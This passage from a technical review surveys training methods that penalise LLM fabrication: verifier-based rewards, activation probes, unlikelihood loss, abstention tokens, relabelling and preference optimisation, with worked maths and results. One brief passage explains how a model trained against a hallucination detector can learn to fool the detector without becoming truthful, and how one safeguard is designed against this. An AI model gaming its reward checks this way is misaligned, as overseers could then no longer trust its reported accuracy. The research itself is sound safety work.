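The choice of source also affects negative verdicts more than positive ones. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The counts per answer from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a penalty acts on.

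### What a check costs

VeriScore checks an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims with 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them. Rajendhran and colleagues report that this takes about 100 seconds per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning because each update requires the rewards first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, using search results for whole sentences. This method was 6.6 times as fast. The new model gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% the opposite label, and it missed 15%. Errors on single claims again partly cancelled, and the scores for whole answers still had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's.

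At Meta, Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's steps but ran them in parallel. Their system extracts claims from all the sentences at once, sends searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and judges the claims in a batch. This cut the time per answer from about 2 minutes to under 5 seconds, but the verifier needed 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as the workers that updated the model. For the final evaluation, the researchers used the original VeriScore, which relies on different language models. The gains remained, which is some evidence that the trained model had not merely learned the quirks of one set of language models. But both versions follow the same procedure, so switching between them would not reveal an error in that procedure.

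Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer. They took that estimate from Min and colleagues, who paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to correct a machine-made list of facts and look each one up. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from the same project of about 9 minutes per biography and about $2,000 for 505 biographies. The Meta run sampled four answers to each of roughly 3,900 prompts. Having people check them all would have cost about $63,000 and taken about 2,350 hours, for a single pass through the prompts with a small model.

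Human checkers make mistakes even when they look up every fact. In the study by Min and colleagues, pairs of checkers agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT but on 88% of those from PerplexityAI, which answers with the help of a search engine. The researchers re-examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that checkers had marked as unsupported and found that three of the verdicts were wrong, typically because the fact was missing from the Wikipedia page of the person described but appeared on another page. Human checking is also expensive, so people are more useful for testing an automatic verifier, or for labelling a small set of examples to train one, than for supplying every reward.

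### Agreement among repeated samples

Tian and colleagues also tried a verifier that needs no documents. It relies on the fact that a language model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact and to give different answers when it hasn't. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from a response and turns each into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". A base model, Llama 1 7B, then answers the question 20 times. The verifier groups the answers by meaning, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

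The idea of grouping by meaning came from work by Kuhn and colleagues on semantic entropy, a measure that takes all the groups into account. In its simplest form, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group,

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree, and it rises as they scatter. Suppose 14 of the 20 answers are "cello". The most common answer's share is 0.7 whatever the other six are, but the semantic entropy is 0.61 if all six are "violin" and 1.15 if they name six different instruments, so it distinguishes a split between two answers from a wider scatter.

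Both measures fail when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time. They can also penalise a true claim if the model knows it only weakly or if the question used to check it is ambiguous. Tian and colleagues point out that half of the answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might be "basketball". Their score also depends on the size of the largest group of answers, even when the claim doesn't belong to that group. If the claim is that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute and all 20 sampled answers are "cello", the false claim gets a perfect score.

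An answer with 23 claims needs 460 short samples, plus the calls to extract and rephrase the claims, but no searches. Tian and colleagues drew the samples from a fixed model. If they had drawn them from the model being trained, that model could have raised its score by making its errors more consistent.

### Probes as a source of reward

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

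To get labelled examples for the probes, the team had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million names, dates, citations and other checkable claims from the answers, then checked them with web searches. It labelled 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as not supported, and found too little information to judge the rest. The team used these labels to train a localisation probe, which marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe, which estimates the probability that the marked claim is a fabrication. The system flags a claim if that probability is 0.7 or higher.

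A separate prompt then tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim. The model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation. One retraction in the published samples reads "I'm not familiar with that specific paper". Before training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of the corrections that Gemini graded succeeded.

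Two more probes supply the reward. One estimates whether a correction fixed the error, and the other whether a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim. The starting model also screens out responses that are illegible or too vague. The maximum reward is lower for retractions (0.65) than for corrections (0.95) because retracting is easier to learn.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to pass the detector without becoming more truthful. To make this harder, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too favourably. Prasad and colleagues conclude that their safeguard worked in this run but accept that longer training might defeat it.

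Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064. The $3,818 excludes the labels used to train the probes. Those would add a one-time cost of roughly $60,000, assuming the same price per search and one paid search per labelling call.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. It describes the trained model together with the probes, with the best of 32 candidate responses chosen for each flagged claim. The model on its own improved much less, as these averages over three runs show:

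| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| After also counting errors they resolved or introduced | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model alone. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections and retractions into the answer as it wrote, because it then made fewer unsupported claims in the remaining text. The last 13 are the net effect of those insertions on the flagged claims. The untrained model with the same probes and inserted responses already cut unsupported claims by about 31%, so much of the reduction does not require reinforcement learning. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the starting model 63.6, so the 10% improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

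On new answers, 85% of the flags were correct, but the probes caught only 56% of the fabrications. The trained model fixed 22% of the caught fabrications, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Before training, when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the model maintained it in roughly 30% to 45% of cases. After training it almost never did, probably because the reward rules give credit only for corrections and retractions. In one sample, the model correctly doubted a businessman it had invented but then denied the existence of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court case. In about 3% of answers, such mistakes disrupted the rest of the text.

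Probes did better than written ratings from the same model. The starting model produced 256 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and responses selected using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected using Gemma's written ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model fabricate more. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so these comparisons would not reveal errors that the probes learned from Gemini. The team checked more than 500 labels by hand to guard against this.

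### How verifier errors reach the reward

A verifier's small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose a verifier catches 85% of false claims but also wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In an answer with 27 true claims and 3 false ones, it flags on average 2.55 false claims and 1.35 true ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. That share rises as the model makes fewer false claims. With only one false claim in 30, the same verifier flags 2.3 claims on average, and 63% of the flags are wrong.

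If one flag removes an answer's reward and the verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an entirely true answer of 30 claims has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of keeping its reward, assuming the errors are independent. In a GRPO group of four such answers, there is a 38% chance that none earns the reward, which leaves the group with no training signal. Otherwise, training almost always favours some of the answers over others that are just as true. A verifier that looks for contradictions in the answer as a whole does not compound errors across claims in this way.

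Rewarding the share of unflagged claims is more forgiving. The entirely true answer scores 95% on average, and the one with three falsehoods scores 87%. When the two are compared directly, the true answer gets fewer flags in about 87% of cases, the same number in 8% and more in 5%. Comparisons over many prompts would therefore push the model towards true answers despite the noise.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the search finds no good page about an obscure scientist, it may leave every true claim about her unsupported. These errors don't average out, because they push training in the same direction each time, so that direction matters more than the error rate.

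### Why overrating is worse than underrating

Kang and colleagues studied whether reward models err by scoring answers too high or too low. They considered FActScore too slow and expensive to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, so they used it to label sample answers, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They then trained a reward model to predict each answer's total.

Suppose the language model adds a false detail to an answer. If the reward model correctly classifies the detail as false, the reward falls by 3 and training makes such details less likely. If it classifies the detail as true, the reward rises by 2 and training makes similar inventions more likely. When the reward model classifies an unfamiliar truth as false, training makes the language model more likely to leave that truth out, so the answer becomes less informative but contains no new falsehood.

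A reward model's mistakes depend on its training examples. Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Some of those answers contained facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't learned, so the reward model learned that unfamiliar claims can deserve high rewards. They trained a second, "conservative" reward model with answers generated by Llama 2 7B itself. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics and received low rewards, so this reward model learned to rate unfamiliar claims low.

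In biographies, 47% of the facts were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. In summaries of book and film plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two models trained by reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model raised the percentage by reducing the number of false ones. FActScore produced both the training labels and the final scores, so these results don't reveal its errors either.

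The effect is easiest to see on obscure subjects. When asked for the premise of "Sam and Friends", the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is vaguer, and its only error is calling the series short films.

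## Why not add a penalty for false statements to the next-word loss?

The most direct way to penalise a claim that a verifier has marked as false would be to add a term to the loss that pretraining and fine-tuning already minimise. Researchers have tried several versions of this. Such a term is easy to write, but it is hard to make it penalise only what is false, and it is very weak when a model is guessing among many possible answers.

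### What the loss contains

For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the next-word loss, also called cross-entropy, is

L = −Σ ln p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

with the sum running over all positions t. It has no term for truth or falsehood.

The next-word loss indirectly lowers the probability of tokens other than the one in the text. At each position, the model computes a raw score (logit) z_k for every token k and converts the scores to probabilities with p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The slope of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the token in the text and p_k for every other token. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the logit of the token in the text and lowers each other logit in proportion to its token's probability. If a text continues "She was born in" with "Vienna", training lowers the logits of "Graz" and "Austria" by the same rule, although "Graz" would be false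 and "Austria" would be true.

### Finding the tokens to penalise

Verifiers judge whole claims, but the loss is computed on individual tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, give the example "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", where only the figure is wrong. A penalty on the whole claim would also make the model less likely to write "total revenue". They sampled groups of eight answers to financial questions from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Wrong tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average, but 94.7% of the groups contained at least one answer with an error. A penalty on whole answers would therefore apply very often, and nearly all of the tokens it made less likely would be correct.

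It isn't always clear which token is wrong. "Milan is the capital of Italy" becomes true if "Rome" replaces "Milan" or "Lombardy" replaces "Italy". Rare names are also difficult because models split them into several tokens. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), once a model generates a wrong first token, it continues the same error. The later tokens may correctly complete the wrong name, so penalising them could mostly damage the model's spelling. *GAW-PO* (2026), a method for weighting tokens within preference pairs, gives larger weights to tokens near the point where an answer goes wrong and small weights to those that only complete the error.

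A penalty on "Italy" after "Milan is the capital of" can also affect the model's predictions in true sentences that contain "Italy". The penalty applies only in the first context, but the network uses the same weights in every context. Kaplan and colleagues saw this kind of interference when training on invented cities with plausible names caused mistakes about real ones.

### Where the probability goes

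Suppose the verifier has found the right token to penalise, c. A natural penalty is the unlikelihood term from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*:

−ln(1 − p_c)

This term is close to zero when c is improbable and grows without limit as p_c approaches 1. Its derivative is p_c with respect to the logit of c, and −p_c · p_k / (1 − p_c) with respect to the logit of any other token k. Training therefore lowers the logit of c and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability.

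Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) derive the same slopes in *PRISM* and point out that the penalty term does not specify what should replace the false token. If the model's second choice is also false, that choice gains the most probability, and the correct token may gain almost none. In one class of confident errors examined in *The Alignment Paradox*, the correct token ranked below 50th in more than 35% of cases.

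A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday might spread 98% of its probability evenly over 365 dates and put the other 2% on "I don't know". For simplicity, each answer here is a single token. Each date has a probability of 0.98 / 365, or 0.2685%. If a penalty removes one wrong date and the other answers share its probability in proportion, "I don't know" rises to 0.02 / (1 − 0.002685), or 2.005%. Removing 182 wrong dates raises it to 3.9%. "I don't know" becomes more likely than all the remaining dates together only after 358 removals.

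In practice, developers add the unlikelihood term to the ordinary loss, which makes the problem worse. If the training text contains the correct birthday, the ordinary loss lowers the logit of "I don't know" by 0.02 (in units of the step size), while an unlikelihood term on one wrong date raises it by about 0.00005. More generally, Welleck and colleagues show that when the two terms are equally weighted, the logits of tokens other than the target and the penalised one rise only if the penalised token has a probability above 50%.

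### Rewarding sampled answers

Checking text that the model has generated creates another obstacle. Training requires calculating how a small change in the model's parameters would change the verifier's score. But such a change doesn't alter a given piece of text, so its score stays the same and has no useful derivative.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with the average reward over all the answers the model might give:

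J = Σ_y p(y) · r(y)

Here r(y) is the verifier's reward for answer y. The rewards are fixed numbers, but the probabilities change smoothly with the logits. Since the derivative of p(y) equals p(y) times the derivative of ln p(y),

∂J/∂z_k = Σ_y p(y) · r(y) · ∂ln p(y)/∂z_k

This is an average over the model's own answers, so a training run can estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them and multiplying each reward by a slope that the network can compute. This is the policy gradient. In the birthday example, the slope of ln p(y) with respect to z_k is 1 − p_k if y is answer k and −p_k otherwise. The sum then simplifies to

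∂J/∂z_k = p_k · (r_k − J)

An answer's logit rises if its reward is above the current average, even if that reward is zero. With a reward of +1 for the right date, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong date, the average reward J is 0.0027 − 0.9773 = −0.9746. "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 and a reward 0.9746 above the average, so the gradient on its logit is 0.02 × 0.9746, or about 0.0195.

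If the developer draws the same samples but instead applies an unlikelihood term to each wrong date, each one raises the logit of "I don't know" by 0.0000538. Wrong dates make up 97.7% of samples, so the average increase is 0.0000526 per sample. The average increase from the reward is about 370 times as large. The table gives the average change in each logit per sample, in millionths of the step size.

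| Answer | Probability | Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | Unlikelihood on wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 2% | +19,493 | +53 |
| The right date | 0.27% | +5,302 | +7 |
| Each wrong date | 0.27% | −68 | −0.16 |

The gap arises because the two methods weight improbable answers differently. For a wrong sample with probability p, the reward's push on the other answers is (1 − p)/p times the unlikelihood term's. This ratio is 371 for one of the dates, and the occasional correct guess brings the average down to 370. At a probability of 50% the two pushes are equal, and at 90% the unlikelihood push is nine times as strong. Multiplying the unlikelihood term by 370 would therefore fix the birthday case but make the penalty on a confident error more than 3,000 times as strong as the reward's. The term suits falsehoods to which a model already assigns high probability, and *Black-Box Hallucination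 Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) proposes using it for those.

The calculation assumes plain policy gradient with many samples. The version of GRPO used in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With eight samples per question, about 83% of groups in the birthday example would contain only wrong dates. All eight rewards would be −1, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. If one answer is "I don't know" and the other seven are wrong dates, the abstention gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong date gets −0.38. So the method works well once the model sometimes abstains, but it can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

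### Unlikelihood and loss truncation

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop repetition. When their baseline model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The tokens to penalise are easy to find because they already appear earlier in the text. The researchers penalised them in ordinary training text and also in the model's own continuations, and penalising them in the continuations substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. False tokens can't be found this way, so someone has to supply them, and the penalty term has all the difficulties described above.

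Loss truncation, introduced in the 2020 paper *Improved natural language generation via loss truncation*, ignores the training examples with the highest loss instead of penalising them. The theory is that many of these examples are noise, such as reference summaries containing details that the article doesn't support. The method needs no verifier, but high loss is an unreliable sign of falsehood, so it can drop obscure true facts and keep popular misconceptions. It also only removes examples, which gives the model no incentive to abstain.

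### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave the probability somewhere to go. They added a special "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's top guess at a position is wrong, the training target moves partly from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

u = ½ · (1 − p(correct) / p(top guess))

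If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and its top guess 40%, then u, the share of the target assigned to "I don't know", is 0.375. The correct token keeps the other 62.5%. When the top guess is correct, u is zero, and the loss includes an unlikelihood term that penalises probability on the "I don't know" token to keep the model from overusing it.

This requires no fact-checking, because the text supplies the correct token. But u measures how much less probable the correct token is than the model's top choice, which isn't the same as measuring ignorance. If a model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and gave the new token almost none, the correct date would tie for most probable and u would be zero. A confident error pushes the model much more strongly toward the new token.

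Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on a billion tokens and tested it on completing factual sentences. The table shows their results for two question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, converted to outcomes per 100 questions. The two comparison methods don't retrain the model. One abstains when the first token's probability is low, and the other abstains when repeated samples disagree.

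| Method | TriviaQA: right / wrong / abstained | PopQA: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 / 48.0 / 0 | 35.5 / 64.5 / 0 |
| Probability threshold | 41.1 / 17.3 / 41.6 | 20.6 / 11.3 / 68.1 |
| Agreement among samples | 52.5 / 24.1 / 23.4 | 20.4 / 9.3 / 70.3 |
| "I don't know" token | 52.0 / 19.7 / 28.3 | 20.5 / 5.7 / 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by more than half with no loss of right ones, which is impressive. On PopQA, the model lost 42% of its right answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as small. Checking whether sampled answers agree works nearly as well on both datasets, though it requires generating several answers to each question.

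The method can also fail. Without the limit of one half on u and the term against overuse, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere. Even with both safeguards, the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters broke down. They initially gave the new token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct.

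Long text is a bigger problem because several words would fit at many positions in a sentence, so a wrong guess about the next word is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the facts. Cohen and colleagues expected the new token to appear so often in longer text that they ignored it when they tested summarisation. Summary quality barely fell (from 17.5 to 17.2 on one set), but a test that ignores the token can't show whether it marks fabrications in long answers. They suggest applying the loss only to words that carry facts, such as names.

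### Relabelling the questions a model can't answer

Another approach keeps the ordinary loss and changes the training answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked a pretrained model each training question once and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly. The main version keeps the correct answer to every question in the training data and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known". This variant is closer to a penalty because it teaches the model to abstain.

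On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA-7B answered 64 of every 100 questions correctly and 36 incorrectly after ordinary fine-tuning. With the variant, it answered 38 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and abstained on 56. The 38 matches the model's accuracy before any fine-tuning, which was also about 38%, because the labels are based on what the model could answer at that point. Fine-tuning then improves the model, but the labels don't change, so the variant seems to have taught it to decline many questions that it could have learned to answer.

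The result on MMLU's multiple-choice questions is worse. The same model answered fewer than 10% of them and got fewer than half of those right. Before fine-tuning it had scored 27% on the test questions, little better than chance with four options, so many of the training questions labelled as known were probably ones it had guessed correctly. The model could learn little from such labels except that "I don't know" is usually the expected answer.

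Zhang and colleagues note that the variant discards correct answers that could have been useful in training, and that it can't express doubt about an answer while giving it. The main version avoids both problems, but its benefits are uneven. They scored it on how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU questions from the training subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 69 out of 100, compared with 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel questions from new subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78 to 75.

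Models still lose correct answers when the labelling is more careful. As a baseline for their own reinforcement learning method, Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and relabelled the question only if all of them were wrong. Averaged over four question sets without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61% to 11% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 10%. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53% to 34%, and its right answers from 32% to 20%. One correct answer in 256 was enough to keep the original label, which may explain why the Llama model still guessed so often. With retrieved documents in the prompt, relabelling cut its wrong answers only from 54% to 49%.

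Two methods from 2025 make related changes to fine-tuning. As Xu and colleagues describe them, SEAL trains a model to reject target tokens that don't match its knowledge, and NOVA filters out training examples that are unfamiliar to the model.

### Weighting individual words in 2026

Recent methods direct the training signal at the words that state a false claim. Xu and colleagues add the unlikelihood term to fine-tuning only at tokens that state a fact. They give each sentence in a training answer a risk score between 0 and 1, raised to match that of any riskier sentence it directly depends on. A higher score means a larger penalty, but the penalty applies only if the training token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was reduced by a fraction equal to the risk score.

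Because of this restriction, the method can make a model less sure of doubtful claims but doesn't penalise the worst ones. Suppose the training token has a probability of 60% and its nearest rival has 20%. At a risk of 0.3, the token would fall to 42% and the rival would rise to 29%, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.6, the token would fall to 24% and the rival would rise to 38%, so the penalty switches off and the ordinary loss trains the model on the risky token. At a risk of 1, the penalty never applies. Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than ordinary fine-tuning, and found that the extra term worked best in small amounts.

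*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of input vectors. One half of its loss contrasts a fabricated answer with a verified one, and the other half is meant to preserve what the model already knows. It averages over the tokens of an answer so that long answers don't get a larger penalty just for being long.

Li and colleagues instead put the word-level signal into reinforcement learning. A language model checks each claim against a supplied document and marks the smallest set of wrong tokens. Each wrong token gets a weight of −1, and the supported factual tokens share a positive total of the same size. With 3 wrong tokens and 100 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.03. This balance matters because penalties alone could make answers shorter, and a fixed bonus for every supported token would encourage padding. An answer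 with no errors gets no signal from this term, so the term does not reward adding safe facts to it. Across three benchmarks and two model sizes, faithfulness to the document was on average 3.1 points higher than with the best competing training method. The term moves probability towards supported statements in the same answer but does not reward abstaining.

*FARCA* (2026) combines a reward for the whole answer with a verifier's verdicts on its individual facts. The verdicts reversed the direction of training for 10.7% of the text spans they covered and changed its strength for another 39.5%. If the verifier was right, a reward for the whole answer alone would have trained the model in the wrong direction on about a tenth of the checked spans.

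Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, train a model to detect errors instead of penalising its output probabilities. They take summaries with inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November", and label each token as faithful or corrupted. They then temporarily replace the part of the model that predicts the next token with a classifier that predicts these labels, and train a small set of weights added to the layers below. Afterwards they remove the classifier, restore the next-token predictor and keep the trained weights.

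They tested this on 11 summarisation datasets that differed from the training data, using an automatic checker to compare each sentence with its source. The method had the best average score across three open models, ahead of token-level unlikelihood, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, though on Llama it was only competitive with the strongest alternative. It also did best on translation from outside the training data. Labelling whole summaries didn't give a similar benefit, and training on faithful tokens alone worked much less well than training on both faithful and unfaithful tokens.

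When the researchers assigned the labels at random as a control, performance dropped sharply on Llama and Gemma, as it should if the labels matter. But Qwen3-8B still beat its untrained version, so part of its gain can't have come from information about which words were false. The tests also always supplied a source text, so they don't show whether the method would help a model that has to answer from memory, as in the birthday example.

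## How do pairs of better and worse answers penalise fabrication?

A word-level penalty works only if a verifier can find the false words, but preference training requires only a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is more truthful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the usual method for training on such pairs.

### The DPO loss

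For one pair of answers, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (the "winner") and y_l the rejected answer (the "loser"). As in the KL penalty, π is the model in training and π_ref the unchanged starting model, so each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

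The formula follows from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π / π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the model's own probabilities can replace a separate reward model.

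Training moves the model in the direction

β · w · (slope of ln π(y_w | x) − slope of ln π(y_l | x))

where w is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model learns the pair. If the rejected answer contains more false claims, the second slope acts as a penalty on the text that contains them.

A pair also specifies which answer should gain probability, which the unlikelihood term does not. In the birthday example, where each answer is a single token with its own logit, a DPO step raises the preferred answer's logit by β · w, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. With β at 0.1, the first step on a pair that prefers "I don't know" to a wrong date raises the logit of "I don't know" by 0.05 (in units of the step size), more than 900 times the increase from the unlikelihood term. But this requires a pair that includes an abstention, and if the model abstains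 2% of the time, ten sampled answers include one in only about 18% of cases.

### Ranking answers by truth

Tian and colleagues built such pairs for long answers without human labels. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported or, in a second version, by the model's average confidence in its claims. They paired every two answers whose scores differed, producing up to about 13,000 pairs per task. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on people and medical conditions not used in training.

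| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Share true | Medical: true / false claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 64% |
| Meta's chat version (RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 75% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 64% |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78% |
| Pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70% |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the Wikipedia pairs cut false claims by 61% in biographies and 49% in medical answers, and the number of true claims rose. Confidence pairs reduced false claims in biographies almost as much, but they are less dependable. With the older Llama 1, they raised the number of false claims per medical answer from 6.3 to 6.9.

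Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the Wikipedia pairs and to grade the results, so they also had people check some of the Llama 1 answers. These checkers found that the share of true claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The gains were therefore real, though the style changed too. GPT-4 rated 31 of 40 answers from the trained Llama 1 as less conversational than those from the fine-tuned model.

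Training on ordinary preference pairs can increase fabrication. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, trained seven open models on general preference data. They counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factuality. After plain DPO, the share of hallucinated answers rose in five of the seven models, for example from 18% to 24% in Qwen2-7B.

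The remedy is to swap the two answers whenever only the preferred one contains a hallucination. For pairs in which only the rejected answer contains one, a margin of 100 is also subtracted from the difference between the two logarithms. With β at 0.1, this raises w from 0.5 to almost 1 and keeps it there until the difference approaches 100, so the penalty hardly fades. In Qwen3-8B, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 42% to 8%, compared with 30% after plain DPO. In Gemma-2-2B, the share still rose, from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the answers, so its errors could inflate the gains.

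Requiring several verifiers to agree can reduce dependence on any one of them. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) scored pairs of summaries with two metrics that take little compute. One compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and the other checks whether the source implies the summary. The researchers kept only pairs that both metrics ranked the same way, discarding 27% to 37%. Compared with using both metrics without this filter, the consistency score rose in 11 of 16 comparisons and fell in five.

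The method helped weak models most. On a set of news articles, BART, a small, older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 on a separate automatic consistency score. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 82.5 to 83.2. BART also improved more when the paired summaries were nearly identical. Dissimilar pairs raised its score only to 72.0. Ye and colleagues argue that when two summaries share most of their words, training can focus on the factual difference.

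### True sentences in rejected answers

Suppose the preferred answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected answer has five of each. DPO adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, so it rewards the two false sentences in the preferred answer and penalises the five true ones in the rejected answer.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those seven out. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence true or false, and the loss becomes

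L = −ln σ( β Σ_T ln [π(s) / π_ref(s)] − β Σ_F ln [π(s) / π_ref(s)] )

The first sum runs over T, the true sentences in the preferred answer, and the second over F, the false sentences in the rejected one. Each sentence's probability depends on the prompt and the sentences before it. The mask removes the reward for false sentences in the preferred answer but doesn't penalise them.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions. They tested it on 177 questions of the same kind about other topics, and on writing biographies, which was not in the training data. All figures are the share of sentences or claims that were true.

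| Model | Same kind of question, ANAH-v2 | Same kind of question, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The mask's advantage is 9 points when ANAH-v2 grades the answers and 2 points when FActScore does. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the smaller figure is probably the safer estimate. In biographies, false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Part of the increase in the share of true claims therefore came from answers making fewer claims overall.

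It is unclear why training on some topics improves answers about others. Gu and colleagues suggest that models confuse related topics, so correcting one also improves answers about the others. Training on topics close to the test topics, as measured by Llama's own internal representations, gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for distant ones. When closeness was measured with other models' representations, the gap was under one point. The model may instead, or as well, learn to leave out doubtful claims on any topic, which would fit the shorter biographies.

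*PORT* (2026) adjusts the weight of individual tokens without a fact-checker. It treats a token as a possible labelling error when the model gives the rejected token far more probability than the preferred one. This is risky for facts, because the same gap would appear when the label is correct and the model is confidently wrong.

### When both answers become less probable

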